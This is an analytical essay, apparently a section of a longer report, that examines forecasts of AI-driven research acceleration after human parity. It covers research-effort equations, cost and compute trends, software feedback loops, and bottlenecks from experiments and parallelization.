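They calculate that the conservative case would raise TFP about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. They give no figure for the aggressive case, but one can be calculated from their equation. The figures in the last column of the table are based on the assumption that total research effort is twice the human level at parity and then grows at a constant rate.

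| Case | Growth in research effort each year | Increase over ten years | Progress in ten years, at the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers only | 4% | 1.5-fold | 10 years |
| One doubling a year | 2-fold | 1,000-fold | About 100 years |
| Half the conservative multiple | 2.5-fold | 9,500-fold | About 140 years |
| Conservative | 5-fold | 10 million-fold | About 300 years |
| Aggressive | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold | About 680 years |

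The conservative case would complete a century of progress in about five years, and the aggressive one in less than three. Diminishing returns are severe in both. The aggressive case has ten million times as much research effort as the conservative one by the end of the decade, but it yields only a little more than twice as much progress. The argument's strength is that, even with such severe diminishing returns, AI research effort could grow far more slowly than in the conservative case and the equation would still give a century of progress in a decade.

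That margin depends on the equation holding far beyond the range of the evidence for it. Between 1930 and 2015, research effort grew by a few dozen times at most. The conservative case applies the same curve to a ten-million-fold increase. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a different curve, suggested by Philip Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in research effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress instead of multiplying it. This might happen if researchers first divided up all the work that can be done in parallel, and then had to wait for experiments that must run one after another.

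On this curve, a ten million-fold increase in effort raises the pace of progress about 13-fold, even if ideas don't get any harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case then "no longer seems clear", especially once ideas do get harder to find. The pace reaches that level only at the end of the decade, so the whole decade yields about 75 years of progress. If ideas also get harder to find as quickly as in the original equation, the total is about 40 years of progress in one decade and 75 in two, which is a dramatic acceleration but less than a century even after two decades. Changing λ from 1 to 0.5 makes little difference to the conclusion, but changing the shape of the curve can reverse it, and no historical data can show which shape is right for increases this large.

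MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by raising the required increase in research effort tenfold, from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They then compare this with a ten billion-fold increase in the conservative case, although their own table gives ten million. The smaller figure still exceeds the requirement by a factor of a thousand. (Whether a factor of ten is a large enough allowance is a question for later.)

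They think a speed-up of tenfold or more is "more likely than not" in the decade after parity if nobody agrees to slow AI down. They allow for an initial delay of a few years while new research turns into technology. They reached this probability by judging the argument as a whole. The equation gives an amount of progress for each set of assumptions, but they don't assign probabilities to the assumptions.

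### Fodor's objections and Moorhouse's reply

James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, objected in 2025 that, among other things, the growth rates of AI and human research effort are not comparable. The figure for AI includes every gain from better algorithms and more computing power, while the figure for people includes only growth in the number of researchers, not the better computers and instruments they get every year.

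This is a fair criticism of the claim that AI effort is growing 600 times faster, but it affects the main calculation less. Suppose better tools have made each human researcher 2% more productive every year. Over a century, that compounds to about a sevenfold gain, so a century of progress would have required about 370 times as much research effort, rather than 50 times. Compressing it into a decade would then take nearly an 8,000-fold increase instead of 1,100-fold. The conservative case would still exceed that more than a thousandfold.

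Fodor also doubts that the trends will last. Many technologies improve quickly at first and then slow down. The cost of reading genomes, for example, fell quickly and then more slowly. Several AI trends could also end together, because investors would probably spend less on computing power if algorithms stopped improving. Fodor saw early signs of a slowdown in GPT-4.5, which offered only a modest improvement for its high cost, and in the mixed reception of Meta's Llama 4.

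Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, likewise explains that many improvements to algorithms help only when developers also use more computing power. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing power. This matters for the conservative case, which assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year after training runs stop growing, not much below the threefold rate measured while runs were growing quickly. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress, but calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question.

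In reply, Moorhouse agreed that nobody should assume the trends will continue. But the computing power used in training had already grown about 100 million-fold since the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Moorhouse argued that someone who knew only that should expect the trend to end eventually, but should spread their guesses about where it ends over many further tenfold increases. Moorhouse also accepted that GPT-4.5 had been disappointing and thought that very early dates for AGI looked less likely than they had six months or a year before. The revised web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that larger training runs might produce smaller and smaller improvements.

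Fodor's remaining objection is to parity itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse base much of their case for it on test results. In 18 months, the best models had gone from barely beating random guesses on difficult science questions to outscoring experts with PhDs. They also matched specialists on machine-learning problems with a time limit of about four hours, and the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, AI could do many month-long tasks within three to six years.

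Fodor replies that test scores are weak evidence of research ability. Psychologists check whether human intelligence tests predict performance on other tasks, but AI developers have done much less of this for their own tests. Models may have seen the questions during training, and they often fail when someone changes a familiar problem or makes it harder. Research also involves many kinds of thinking that a multiple-choice science exam doesn't measure.

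Moorhouse largely agreed and explained why the gap matters. If AI makes a fifth of a researcher's work 1,000 times faster but the researcher still has to do the rest, the whole job gets at most 25% faster. AI reaches parity only when it can do nearly every part of research, including the parts that no test covers.

Some of Fodor's evidence is out of date. In 2025 he knew of no case in which language models had significantly sped up scientific research, but Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026 Epoch AI was publishing data on AI's growing role in mathematics papers. However, models that score well on tests still fall short at real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 researchers there gave six leading models real tasks from their own jobs. None met the standard the researchers expect of an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's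 GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index of test results. This supports Fodor's doubts about when parity will arrive, but it has little bearing on what would happen afterward.

Moorhouse concluded that a large acceleration after parity is plausible but not overwhelmingly likely. That is compatible with "more likely than not", but falls short of the near-certainty that a thousandfold margin might seem to justify. Moorhouse also thought it unlikely that technology would be advancing ten times faster in all fields by 2030.

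### The trends in 2026

Newer figures for computing power are close to those MacAskill and Moorhouse gave in March 2025. They estimated that the computing power used to train notable models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and in December 2026 Our World in Data put it at 4.3-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which matches MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate for running AI. Useful capacity may be growing faster. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as raw speed, rose 4.6-fold in a year.

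The figures for training are less certain than they look. About half of the notable models in the database behind the 4.3-fold estimate have no figure for training compute, and many of these are the newest leading ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that the company had used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, while outsiders had typically guessed higher. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do, though computing power might still be the most important resource for AI research.

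Kaplan's finding mostly strengthens the conservative case, in which training runs have stopped growing and further gains must come from algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse attributed a threefold gain each year to algorithms and a 4.5-fold gain to larger training runs. If algorithms contribute more than that, a shortage of power would slow AI less than they assumed. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so the finding does not show that progress would continue at the same rate without more of it.

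Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper vary far more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, which fell 13-fold a year on average. That is somewhat faster than the tenfold rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse used. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

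However, the decline in cost slows from a rate of 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. The slower rate may be the better guide to the decade after parity, since the 25-fold figure depends on AI of a fixed ability getting cheaper year after year.

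Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reaches a much lower estimate from about 21,000 posted prices. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell about 2.1-fold each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens per task to write out long chains of reasoning. The 2.1-fold estimate is uncertain, since excluding tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the annual rate by a factor of about 1.6.

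Combining each of these rates with 2.5-fold growth in computing power gives a rough range for the growth of AI research effort. The figures in the last column come from the same equation as before, assuming the growth lasts for ten years after parity.

| How fast AI gets cheaper | Growth in AI research effort each year | Progress in ten years, at the usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, average) | 33-fold | About 740 years |
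| 10-fold (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 25-fold | About 680 years |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, after two years) | 12-fold | About 500 years |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | 5-fold | About 300 years |
| No fall (Zhu, per completed task) | 2.5-fold | About 140 years |

Prices are an imperfect guide to research effort because they include profits, and because a task that costs the same as last year may now get a better answer. But even if completed tasks never get cheaper, growth in computing power alone would be enough for a century of progress in a decade, provided the equation holds and the growth continues for ten years. If that growth slowed to below about 34% a year, even two decades would be too short.

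The supply of AI workers looks like the easier part of the argument to defend. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that, at the upper bound, nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models, about 200 times the number of human researchers. But most of these agents could not do a researcher's job, and adding more would bring parity closer only if they could.

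## Could AI speed up its own development, and does that change the odds?

AI systems might help turn today's agents into capable researchers. Developing AI is a kind of research, and AI companies already give much of the work to AI. Better AI could do more of it, which would produce still better AI, and so on. In this software feedback loop, AI improves the algorithms, code and training data behind AI without more computing hardware. Hardware can improve through a similar loop, but a chip factory takes years to build, while a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately.

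*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an "intelligence explosion" as AI-driven progress that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work. That would be enough to do the work of 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computing power to run than current models do.

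### What r measures

The research equation from the previous section also describes this loop, if A now stands for the quality of AI software instead of the level of all technology. Once AI does all AI research, research effort rises in step with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The equation then simplifies to:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

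Here c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If β is larger, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for technology overall, 0.75 and 2.4, give an r of only 0.31. So the loop can accelerate only if good ideas run out much more slowly in AI software than in the economy as a whole.

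The table shows what happens if the first doubling of software quality takes six months and λ is 1.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 20 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 7 years | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| All ten doublings | 27 years | 5 years | 26 months |

Even at r = 0.7, replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones would probably speed up progress greatly at first. Progress would then slow, whereas at r = 1.5 it would keep accelerating.

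### Is r above 1?

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

Chan and colleagues average these results and work out how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation:

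1. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The pace has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current rate, this takes about 17 months.

At that point, AI would progress as much in about five weeks as it now does in a year, if r stayed the same and nothing else slowed it down.

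The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.4 is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while most models assume it makes progress at most twice as fast. With the same r but MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ of 0.75, the tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years, and software would have to become about 60,000 times better along the way instead of about 370 times. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible on fixed hardware, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

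Chan and colleagues give several reasons the estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the period Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the gains they credit to research may have depended on larger training runs. That would make r too high for a loop on fixed hardware. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. Counting the people who write papers is also a crude way to measure research effort.

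I would not read much into the exact figures.

The data make an accelerating loop plausible, but they aren't precise enough to tell whether r is 1.4 or 0.9, and so whether progress would speed up or slow down.

### The dispute over computing power

Chan and colleagues consider four frictions: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time, such as training runs. Of these, the estimates of r account only for diminishing returns.

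AI researchers test most ideas by running experiments on expensive chips. A thousandfold increase in researchers would achieve much less if they had to share the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for instance by designing better experiments. They used figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

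Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely replace computing power, and the loop can accelerate under the usual condition on r. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips eventually caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. The loop could then explode only if ideas got *easier* to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

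Their two models gave opposite answers. When they measured computing power directly, σ was 2.58, so researchers could easily replace computing power. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

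Both models can fit the same history. Suppose a company's computing power per researcher rises 100-fold, but its largest model also takes 100 times as much computing power to train. The company seems to have switched from expensive people to cheap chips if we measure computing power, yet each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before. The right measure depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Researchers already predict some results from very small training runs, but other improvements appear only at large scale.

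The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company had always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If that ratio changed over time, the second result in particular could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance. The ratio may be wrong even for 2024, the year it comes from. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing that year for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

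Data could be a constraint too. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. But models can learn mathematics and programming by checking their own attempts, and AI research has similarly quick feedback. Feedback in biology is often slower, so AI that speeds up its own development could become excellent at AI research well before it became excellent at biology.

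### Training runs and hard-to-automate tasks

The longest training runs take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. At ten times the current pace, software quality would double about every two weeks, so a new model that took three months to train would have to be about 100 times better than the last one. Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after training, or by making training so efficient that shorter runs were enough. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either approach would help.

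*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows why this delay matters in theory. Most models of the loop treat improvement as continuous, so when r is above 1 they predict infinite progress by a fixed date. With λ at 1 and r at 1.5, as in the table above, that date is 29 months after the start. But a real loop advances in steps, and Ord calls the length of each step the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit before any date, so progress never becomes infinite, no matter how much each step adds.

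Progress could still be extremely fast. Ord thinks one likely course is for the growth rate to climb from its human-driven level to a much higher machine-driven one, stay there for a while, and then fall as AI approaches some limit. A century of technological progress in a decade would not require an infinite burst, so Ord's result does little to rule it out. The result does weaken any forecast that takes a date from one of the continuous models. Ord also warns that nobody can tell from a finite stretch of accelerating progress whether the acceleration will continue to the extreme.

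Tasks that only people can do would impose a different limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software improvements that let the same chips do more AI research from those that reduce the share of tasks people must do. If people still had to do an essential twentieth of the work at their usual speed, research could go at most 20 times as fast. Making AI capable of the remaining tasks would raise this limit, but running more copies of the same AI would not.

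Cunningham and colleagues expect AI's uneven abilities to produce "growth spurts". Suppose AI is good at making chips run existing calculations efficiently, but poor at inventing new model designs. If the chips already reach 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency before that spurt ends. Progress then depends on the research that AI has not accelerated.

Other feedback loops could make up for a weak software loop. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek developed a general theory of how such loops combine in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. Progress accelerates when the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of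 0.7 would fade by itself, but an economic loop of 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1. Davidson and colleagues also find that automating software and hardware research quickly enough could in principle cause explosive growth even if some tasks remained hard to automate. But this combined loop would run more slowly because it depends on manufacturing chips.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

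AI companies published unusually detailed figures on their own research in 2026. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of code approved at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar findings. By mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures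 suggest. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up by as much, partly because researchers still have to do the rest at their usual pace, as Moorhouse noted. When code is easier to produce, they may also use it on less valuable projects. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents alone had made them more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

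Faster researchers also don't speed up progress in proportion, because they still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, but the company thought doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. Surveys like Anthropic's are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized a different survey, cited in a February 2026 Anthropic risk report, for its small sample and framing, and pointed to earlier METR research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

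Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. On their rough figures, progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so gains of 15% a point would have made the staff about nine times as productive. Even if their fourfold estimate were right, the gain would be only about 9% a point.

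The 9% is an average, and newer models probably add more per point than older ones did. The threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year, and nobody outside the companies has good data on either. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was getting stronger but was not yet self-sustaining.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since found a substantial acceleration at the company, after METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They found no obvious bottleneck that would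 prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the test results. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

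If METR is roughly right, Anthropic overestimated the productivity gain needed to double the pace, and Redwood's guess looks better. But a doubled pace does not show that r is above 1, because r depends on what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, and AI companies have been adding chips and staff quickly. At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went to AI coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, and no company can repeat that many times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but the doubling does not show whether it will.

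### Thorstad's case against the loop

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and argues that its supporters have mostly assumed the rapid growth they need to explain.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A single slow step can hold back a whole process. Hardware will run into physical limits. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement.

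The chip example shows that ideas can get much harder to find without r falling below 1. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, which implies an r of about 5. That figure is too high for a loop driven by AI labor alone, because it includes spending on equipment as research effort.

The argument about linear improvement depends on the choice of scale. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially. Both descriptions are equally correct. The scale that matters for the loop is how much more research a better model can do, which chess ratings don't measure.

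Physical limits would eventually stop the loop, but AI could become far better than it is now before then. Thorstad's point about slow steps is the hardest to answer, because Whitfill and Wu's results are compatible with either a severe shortage of computing power or none. Thorstad also seems right that the evidence doesn't justify confidence in an intelligence explosion. But someone could accept his whole argument and still expect a century of technological progress in a decade, because that doesn't require AI to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

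### How much the loop changes the odds

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case produces about 300 years of progress in the decade after parity, even without a software feedback loop. Adding the loop after parity makes less difference than one might expect because research effort is already so plentiful. In their aggressive case, ten million times as much effort little more than doubles the total progress. If their equation fails because experiments are slow, more AI researchers would help even less.

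The loop matters more for the date of parity. Suppose AI can do all AI research in 2030 but would need another ten years of progress at today's pace to do most other research. At twice today's pace, parity would come in 2035. If the pace rose tenfold over 17 months, as Chan and colleagues calculate, and then stayed there, parity would come in about 2032. This assumes that AI's ability to do other research improves as quickly as its software, which may not be true where models have to learn from slow experiments.

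If AGI arrives earlier, a century of progress by any given year becomes more likely. One of the cautious illustrations earlier used a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039, a 50% chance that a speed-up follows, and an 80% chance that nothing interrupts it, for a total of 8%. If the loop has a 50% chance of working, and a working loop would double the chance of AGI by 2039 to 40%, the overall chance of AGI by then is 30% and the total rises to 12%.

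Some of that gain could disappear if rapid progress alarmed governments into slowing it. Chan and colleagues already want policymakers to prepare ways to slow an intelligence explosion. If the chance of no interruption fell from 80% to 60%, the total would drop back to 9%.

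## How far would experiments, equipment and adoption slow progress down?

Even if no government slowed AI down, AIs doing research would have to wait for physical processes. Cells take time to divide, and a drug trial can't end until doctors have seen what happens to the patients. Skeptics of a century of progress in a decade often accept that AI could make thinking cheap and fast. They argue that research also takes experiments, equipment and time, and that these would soon limit the speed of progress.

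### The arithmetic of a slow step

Imagine a research project that takes ten months: seven of thinking (planning, calculating, writing) and three of experiments. If AI makes the thinking instant while the experiments take as long as before, the project still takes three months. It runs 3.3 times faster, and smarter AI can't improve on that unless it also shortens the experiments. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law:

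speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI accelerates, and S is how many times faster AI makes that share. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science and calculates that making 40% of the work 90 times faster speeds up the whole job by only about 65%. By the same formula, AI would have to accelerate more than 90% of the work to make the whole job ten times faster, and more than 80% to make it five times faster.

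But a laboratory can often speed up its experiments with the money it saves on thinking. If thinking used to take seven tenths of the budget and now costs almost nothing, the same budget can pay for 3.3 times as many technicians and instruments. If these get the experiments done 3.3 times as fast, the three months shrink to 27 days and the whole project runs 11 times as fast. This could work for a search through 1,000 candidate materials, which technicians can test side by side, but not for a study of how mice age, because more technicians and instruments would not make the mice age faster.

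The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another, as in the dispute over computing power for AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a formula for the fastest pace that research can reach when AI does a share *a* of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, while people do the rest:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

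| Share of research tasks that AI does | σ = 0 (no substitution) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 70% | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 120-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

The laboratory that moved its budget to experiments corresponds to σ = 0.5. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with σ below 1 in every field and a median of about 0.5. But those estimates come from differences among the people on research teams, and machines might be easier or harder to substitute. As a rough check, Jones points out that a computer can solve in a minute a large statistical problem that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything close to that much.

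About two thirds of research spending in the United States goes to labor, and the rest goes to equipment, materials and buildings. Jones calculates that at σ = 0.5, making all the non-labor inputs infinitely productive would speed up research only 2.25-fold, because people would still do their share at the old speed. If AI could improve only half of those inputs, the gain would be 1.44-fold. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to also take over about half of the tasks that people do now. If AI took over 90% of those tasks, the maximum speed-up would be 225-fold.

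These are upper limits on the initial speed-up, before ideas get harder to find. They also assume that telescopes and centrifuges improve as much as AI does. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Jones expects the speed-up to vary widely by field. AI that did all the desk work of science but none of the bench work could speed up a field by more or less than tenfold, depending on how much of the field's work people do at a desk.

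### Can extra thinking replace equipment?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a version of the research equation that separates thinking from physical inputs:

growth rate of A = α × (C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

C is cognitive work, and P is physical labor and equipment. The 0.7 comes from labor's share of US research spending. If P stays fixed, making technology advance ten times faster immediately takes about 80 times as much cognitive work, compared with 21.5 times as much without the physical term. To keep up that pace, cognitive work must then grow 57% a year instead of 40%.

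Over a full decade the difference is larger. A century of progress in ten years requires nearly 1,100 times as much research effort, according to the exact calculation earlier. With fixed equipment, it requires about 22,000 times as much cognitive work. This 20-fold increase is twice the tenfold allowance that MacAskill and Moorhouse make for physical limits, but their conservative case is still more than 400 times the 22,000-fold requirement.

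| Growth in AI research effort each year | Progress in ten years, thinking only | Progress in ten years, fixed equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | About 100 years | About 57 years |
| 2.5-fold | About 140 years | About 83 years |
| 5-fold (conservative case) | About 300 years | About 180 years |
| 25-fold (aggressive case) | About 680 years | About 440 years |

Under this equation, a shortage of equipment would delay a century of progress but not prevent it, because the equation assumes that σ is 1, which means enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage. But if σ is 0.5, as in the median field that Jones describes, even unlimited thinking with fixed equipment would make research effort only 3.3 times as productive, and a decade would bring about 19 years of progress. Moving the whole research budget to equipment and the people who run it would raise that to about 35 years.

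To get a century of progress in ten years at σ = 0.5, the world would have to expand its research equipment by about 90% a year. To get it in twenty years, about 30% a year would be enough. Whether either is feasible depends mainly on how well thinking can replace experiments and how fast equipment can grow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that thinking can replace many experiments. AI researchers could reanalyze old data and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most informative experiments and studying the results. Einstein developed general relativity largely through mathematics and thought experiments rather than new measurements. Simulations could replace some physical tests in fields such as materials science, biochemistry and robotics.

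Their best example is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Determining these in a laboratory would have taken a vast amount of labor. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. AlphaFold greatly multiplied the value of those experiments but still depended on them, and few fields have such a large and tidy collection of past results. Amodei points out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and that superintelligent physicists might not do much better until someone built a bigger accelerator.

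### Research that people can't divide up

More equipment doesn't help if each experiment depends on the result of the last one. This is the reasoning behind Trammell's logarithmic curve, mentioned earlier, which MacAskill and Moorhouse write as:

growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

Here θ (theta) is a constant and S is research effort. If extra effort is as useful today as in the original equation, each tenfold increase in effort adds about 1.7 times today's pace. Going ten times faster then takes about 160,000 times as much effort instead of 21.5 times. This is why, on this curve, the conservative case no longer gives a century of progress in a decade, even with ten million times as much effort.

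Trammell (2026) develops the idea into a theory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Unlike a second factory, a second research team may add almost nothing, because it may only repeat the first team's discoveries. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results.

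A robot factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because the engineers have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. But the standard equation allows technology to advance at any speed if there are enough researchers.

Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever helps researchers to work side by side. An accurate simulation of the production line would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. So would software for coordinating teams of AI agents. At any moment, either the amount of research effort or the ability to divide it sets the limit on progress, whichever is scarcer. What happens after AI automates research then depends on how quickly that ability improves:

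- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard predictions hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Even the last possibility could bring a century of progress in a decade, if the rate of progress rose tenfold. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. The theory mainly weakens forecasts of when that would happen, because they rely on growth rates from a period when researchers were usually scarcer than ways to divide their work.

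AI researchers would be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train AI researchers to be more varied than any human team, though.

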